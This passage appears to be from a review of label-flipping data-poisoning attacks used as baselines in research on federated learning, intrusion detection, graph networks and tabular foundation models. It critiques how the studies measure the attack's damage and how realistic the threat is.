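At 6%, the fixed-pair attack makes the ideal learner misclassify every image in the source class, while the other three attacks cause no errors. Past its limit, the fixed-pair attack lowers overall accuracy only to 90%, because the other nine classes are unaffected. Past their own limits, the attack that flips labels to a single class lowers accuracy to 10%, and the other two lower it to zero.

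Federated learning experiments often use fixed pairs of classes, relabelling examples of one as the other. *Federated Learning Under Attack* (Nowroozi, Haider and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier study in which 2% to 50% of participants were malicious and made changes such as relabelling aeroplanes as birds. *Securing federated learning* reports that even a few malicious participants can substantially reduce accuracy and recall, especially when they target specific classes.

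All four rules mostly produce semantic-inconsistent labels. If 2% of the images are ambiguous and each of those has one acceptable alternative label, flipping to a random class produces an acceptable label about once in 450 flips, or about seven times in the 3,000 flips. Flipping between a fixed pair such as 4 and 9 would produce more acceptable labels, and a pair such as truck and deer would produce almost none.

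A cyclic shift depends on the order of the class list, which is usually arbitrary. In CIFAR-10's standard order, shifting labels by one place relabels cats as deer, while shifting them by two places relabels cats as dogs. The flip rate is the same, but cats are much easier to confuse with dogs than with deer.

When researchers assign a "random class", some draw it from all the classes, including the true one, while others exclude the true one. If the true class is included, relabelling 20% of a dataset changes on average only 18% of the labels with ten classes, and only 10% with two.

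### Network intrusion detection

An intrusion detection system classifies network connections, called flows, as benign or malicious. In *Evaluating Label Flipping Attack in Deep Learning-Based NIDS*, Mohammadian, Lashkari and Ghorbani (2023) trained a small neural network to recognise benign traffic and 14 types of attack. They randomly selected flows from each class and replaced each one's label with any of the others, raising the flip rate from 10% to 70%. On CIC-IDS2017, a public dataset of 2.8 million flows, average accuracy fell from 98% to 29%. It fell almost as far on a larger dataset from the same source.

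Random flips should do much less damage than this. With 15 classes and 70% of labels flipped, 30% of the flows in each class keep their true label, while each wrong label appears on about 5%. An ideal learner would still recognise clear cases.

The results would make more sense if the test labels were flipped too. A network that was as good as before would then be marked wrong on every flipped test flow, so its measured accuracy would be roughly its clean accuracy times 1 − ε. This table compares that prediction with the reported accuracy on the version of CIC-IDS2017 with 20% malicious traffic.

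| Labels flipped | Reported accuracy | Clean accuracy × (1 − ε) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 10% | 88.1% | 87.9% |
| 30% | 68.2% | 68.4% |
| 50% | 48.7% | 48.8% |
| 70% | 29.2% | 29.3% |

The recall figures support the same conclusion. The paper averages recall, the share of a class that the network recognises, over all classes. This average fell from 87.8% to 38.4% when only 10% of labels were flipped. Flipping 10% of the benign flows in the full dataset would add about 16,000 of them to each attack class, including one that has only 652 genuine examples. A perfect classifier scored against such labels would have an average recall of about 33%.

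A classifier that memorised its training labels could also lose accuracy in proportion to the flip rate, even with correct test labels. But this network had only about 89,000 parameters, probably too few to memorise random labels on such a large dataset. Mohammadian and colleagues describe flipping training labels but do not say whether the test labels stayed correct. Until someone checks the test labels, their figures are poor evidence of how much damage random flips do.

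Nowroozi and colleagues tested label flipping on a simpler version of the task with only two classes, benign and malicious. In federated learning with two clients, they flipped between 1% and 25% of one client's labels. The results did not vary consistently with the flip rate. On their CIC data, accuracy was 96.8% without an attack, 4.3% with 1% of labels flipped, 96.8% with 3%, 3.2% with 10% and 92.0% with 25%.

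An accuracy of 3.2% in a two-class problem means the model has almost perfectly reversed its answers, which flipping 10% of one client's labels should not cause. More likely, the networks had barely learned the task. The clients' losses after training were between 0.64 and 0.75, close to the loss of ln 2, or 0.69, for a model that gives each class a probability of one half. When predictions are that close to even, a slight change in the parameters could switch nearly all of them. The accuracies of 96.8% and 3.2%, which sum to 100%, also suggest that the model was assigning almost everything to one class, and then to the other.

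Nowroozi and colleagues conclude that label flipping failed, but their definition of success made failure likely. They measured the attack success rate by reversing every test label and recalculating accuracy, which in a two-class problem gives one minus the ordinary accuracy. They required both the ordinary accuracy and the attack success rate to be at least 40%, so a label-flipping attack could succeed only if it left accuracy between 40% and 60%.

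Nowroozi (2025) later poisoned one client in ten, and this version of *Federated Learning Under Attack* reports that label flipping had no significant effect on the server's accuracy. *Investigating the Impact of Label-flipping Attacks against Federated Learning* (Lavaur, Busnel and Autrel, 2025), a systematic study of federated intrusion detection, reports effects ranging from severe to highly mitigated. The effects depended on the dataset's characteristics and on hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training. The same flip rate can therefore have different effects, even within one domain.

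### Graphs, tables and sequences of tasks

In a graph, the examples are nodes joined by connections, such as people in a social network. In *Adversarial Attacks on Locally Private Graph Neural Networks*, Varun, Hong and colleagues (2026) include label flipping as one of two "classical attacks" before introducing their own. The attacker picks influential nodes, such as those with the most connections, and changes their labels at random. This attack is slightly stronger than the usual baseline because only the new labels are random, not the choice of nodes.

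To protect privacy, each person's device in the system under attack randomly flips some labels before sending them to the server. The attacker flips labels before this step, so the privacy noise partly hides the attacker's changes. Suppose there are two classes, the attacker flips a random 10% of labels, and the privacy step then flips a random 30%. The share of wrong labels that reaches the server rises from 30% without the attack to only 34% with it, because the privacy step changes some of the attacker's flips back.

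However, the attack weakens the remaining signal by a fifth. The signal in two-class labels is proportional to one minus twice the error rate, and the attack lowers this value from 0.40 to 0.32. The server also estimates true labels by combining the labels of neighbouring nodes, so a flip on a well-connected node could affect many estimates.

Tabular foundation models read labelled rows, called the context, at prediction time, so an attacker can flip labels without interfering with training. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* gave two such models 2,000 rows of network traffic, half of them malicious, and relabelled some malicious rows as benign, which is a fixed-pair attack. The paper repeated each setting five times.

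At the highest flip rate, 20%, TabPFN-2.5 still classified 98.9% of unmodified test rows correctly on CIC-IDS2017, while TabICL's accuracy fell to 88.2%. The results were similar on traffic from internet-connected devices, at 99.6% for TabPFN-2.5 and 86.9% for TabICL. The paper does not specify whether the 20% is a share of all rows or of the malicious ones, so the attacker could have flipped 400 rows or only 200.

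Comparing the paper's backdoor with label flipping helps show how strong the backdoor is. With ten poisoned rows, or 0.5% of the context, TabPFN-2.5 classified 95.9% of malicious CIC-IDS2017 rows containing the trigger as benign, and TabICL classified 99.7% of them as benign. Flipping labels at the same rate had little effect on accuracy. The two measures are different, but the comparison suggests that the trigger, not the wrong labels alone, gives the attacker control.

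The researchers trained a third model in the experiment, XGBoost, on clean labels as a control, so flips did not affect it at any rate. This result does not measure its robustness.

Label flipping also serves as a baseline in continual learning, the setting of *PACOL*, where a model learns several tasks in turn. An attacker can flip labels in only one task, so researchers should state whether a flip rate refers to one task or to all of them. With five tasks of equal size, flipping 20% of the labels in one task changes 4% of all labels.

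### A weak attack can flatter a defence

Random flips are far from the worst case, so a defence that withstands them may look stronger than it is. For example, in *Bayesian Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, Karakulev, Zafar and colleagues (2025) compared rules for combining model updates from 20 clients, four of which were malicious. In the label-flipping attack, those four applied a cyclic shift to all their labels.

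The researchers also tested two stronger attacks. In sign flipping, malicious clients reverse the direction of their updates and quadruple their size. In the backdoor attack, they add a trigger to images of one class and relabel them as another class. This table shows results on CIFAR-10 when the clients' data were relatively similar.

| Server's rule | Accuracy under label flipping | Accuracy under sign flipping | Backdoor success rate |
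|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 40% | 10% | 99% |
| Median | 91% | 85% | 40% |
| Trimmed mean | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Geometric median | 91% | 86% | 15% |
| Krum | 90% | 90% | 8% |
| Bayesian rule | 89% | 90% | 8% |

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates, and Krum keeps the updates that lie closest to one another. The paper's own Bayesian rule estimates how likely each client is to be honest and weights that client's update accordingly.

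Label flipping shows that plain averaging is unsafe, but it barely separates the five robust rules. With eight malicious clients, all five still had accuracies of about 88% to 91% under label flipping, while sign flipping reduced the median's accuracy to 65%. Karakulev and colleagues therefore put the label-flipping results in an appendix. A developer who relied on those results alone might choose the trimmed mean, which is among the most accurate rules under label flipping but gives almost no protection against the backdoor.

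The poor result for plain averaging also depends on the federated setting. A 20% cyclic shift leaves the true label in a clear majority, so an ideal learner with all the data would lose no accuracy. But the server averages the parameters of separately trained networks rather than taking a majority vote on their labels. Four networks that have learned the shifted labels well can probably disrupt that average much more than the same flips would disrupt a single network trained on all the data.

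Lu, Kamath and Yu already gave reason to doubt label flipping as a test of neural networks in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2022). They classified attacks by what the attacker knows and placed the 2011 label-flipping attack among those that use only the training data, without knowledge of the model or the training procedure. They found such attacks weak and often ineffective against deep networks.

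Lu and colleagues instead treated poisoning as a game in which the attacker moves first and the developer responds by training the best model they can on the poisoned data. Their attacker trains a separate network to produce the poisoned examples, so it can create tens of thousands at once. The attacker can also design the inputs as well as the labels, and this greater access accounts for part of its advantage over label flipping.

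The weakness that Lu and colleagues observed applies to random flipping, which remains the most common baseline, but not to label flipping in general. Well-chosen flips, such as BadLabel's, can do much more damage to deep networks.

Supporters of the baseline can reply that random flipping is meant to give a lower bound on the harm an attacker can do, since the most damaging set of flips must do at least as much harm as a random set of the same size. If a defence fails against random flips, researchers don't need to run a computationally demanding attack to show that it is unsafe. Passing the test shows only that the worst-case accuracy is no higher than the accuracy measured.

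A certified defence approaches the same quantity from below:

certified accuracy ≤ worst-case accuracy ≤ accuracy under any attack tested.

The certificates of Rosenfeld and colleagues give the lower limit. Random flips could give an upper limit, and a well-chosen attack would probably give a tighter one. All three must refer to the same model, test data and number of flips.

The strength of the baseline also depends on how researchers handle repeated random draws, and two studies that both called their flips random handled them differently. Xiao and colleagues reported the most damaging of ten draws, which strengthens the baseline. Mohammadian and colleagues reported the average of ten, but built each higher flip rate on the least damaging draw from the previous rate, which may weaken it.

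### How realistic is the threat?

Many experiments assume more control than a real attacker is likely to have. Karakulev and colleagues, who tested up to 45% malicious clients, acknowledge recent research suggesting such high shares may be unrealistic. Even at 20%, an attacker would have to control 200,000 phones in a federated system of a million. Flipping 70% of a company's stored labels would usually require a serious breach of its database. Lu and colleagues consider any change to existing training data less realistic than adding new examples, although their argument is weaker where outsiders provide the labels.

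Spammers' attempts to mislead Gmail's filter show that attackers try to corrupt labels in practice, but not that they succeed. A spammer who sends messages to their own accounts and marks them "not spam" is injecting mislabelled examples rather than flipping existing labels.

Such an attacker would also have little reason to flip labels at random. Suppose 200 recipients report one spam message, and the filter labels each message by majority vote, counting all accounts equally. A spammer who controls 201 accounts that received the message could outvote them. If the filter gets a million reports a day, those 201 false labels are only 0.02% of the total. Flipping 201 labels at random across all the mail would have almost no effect.
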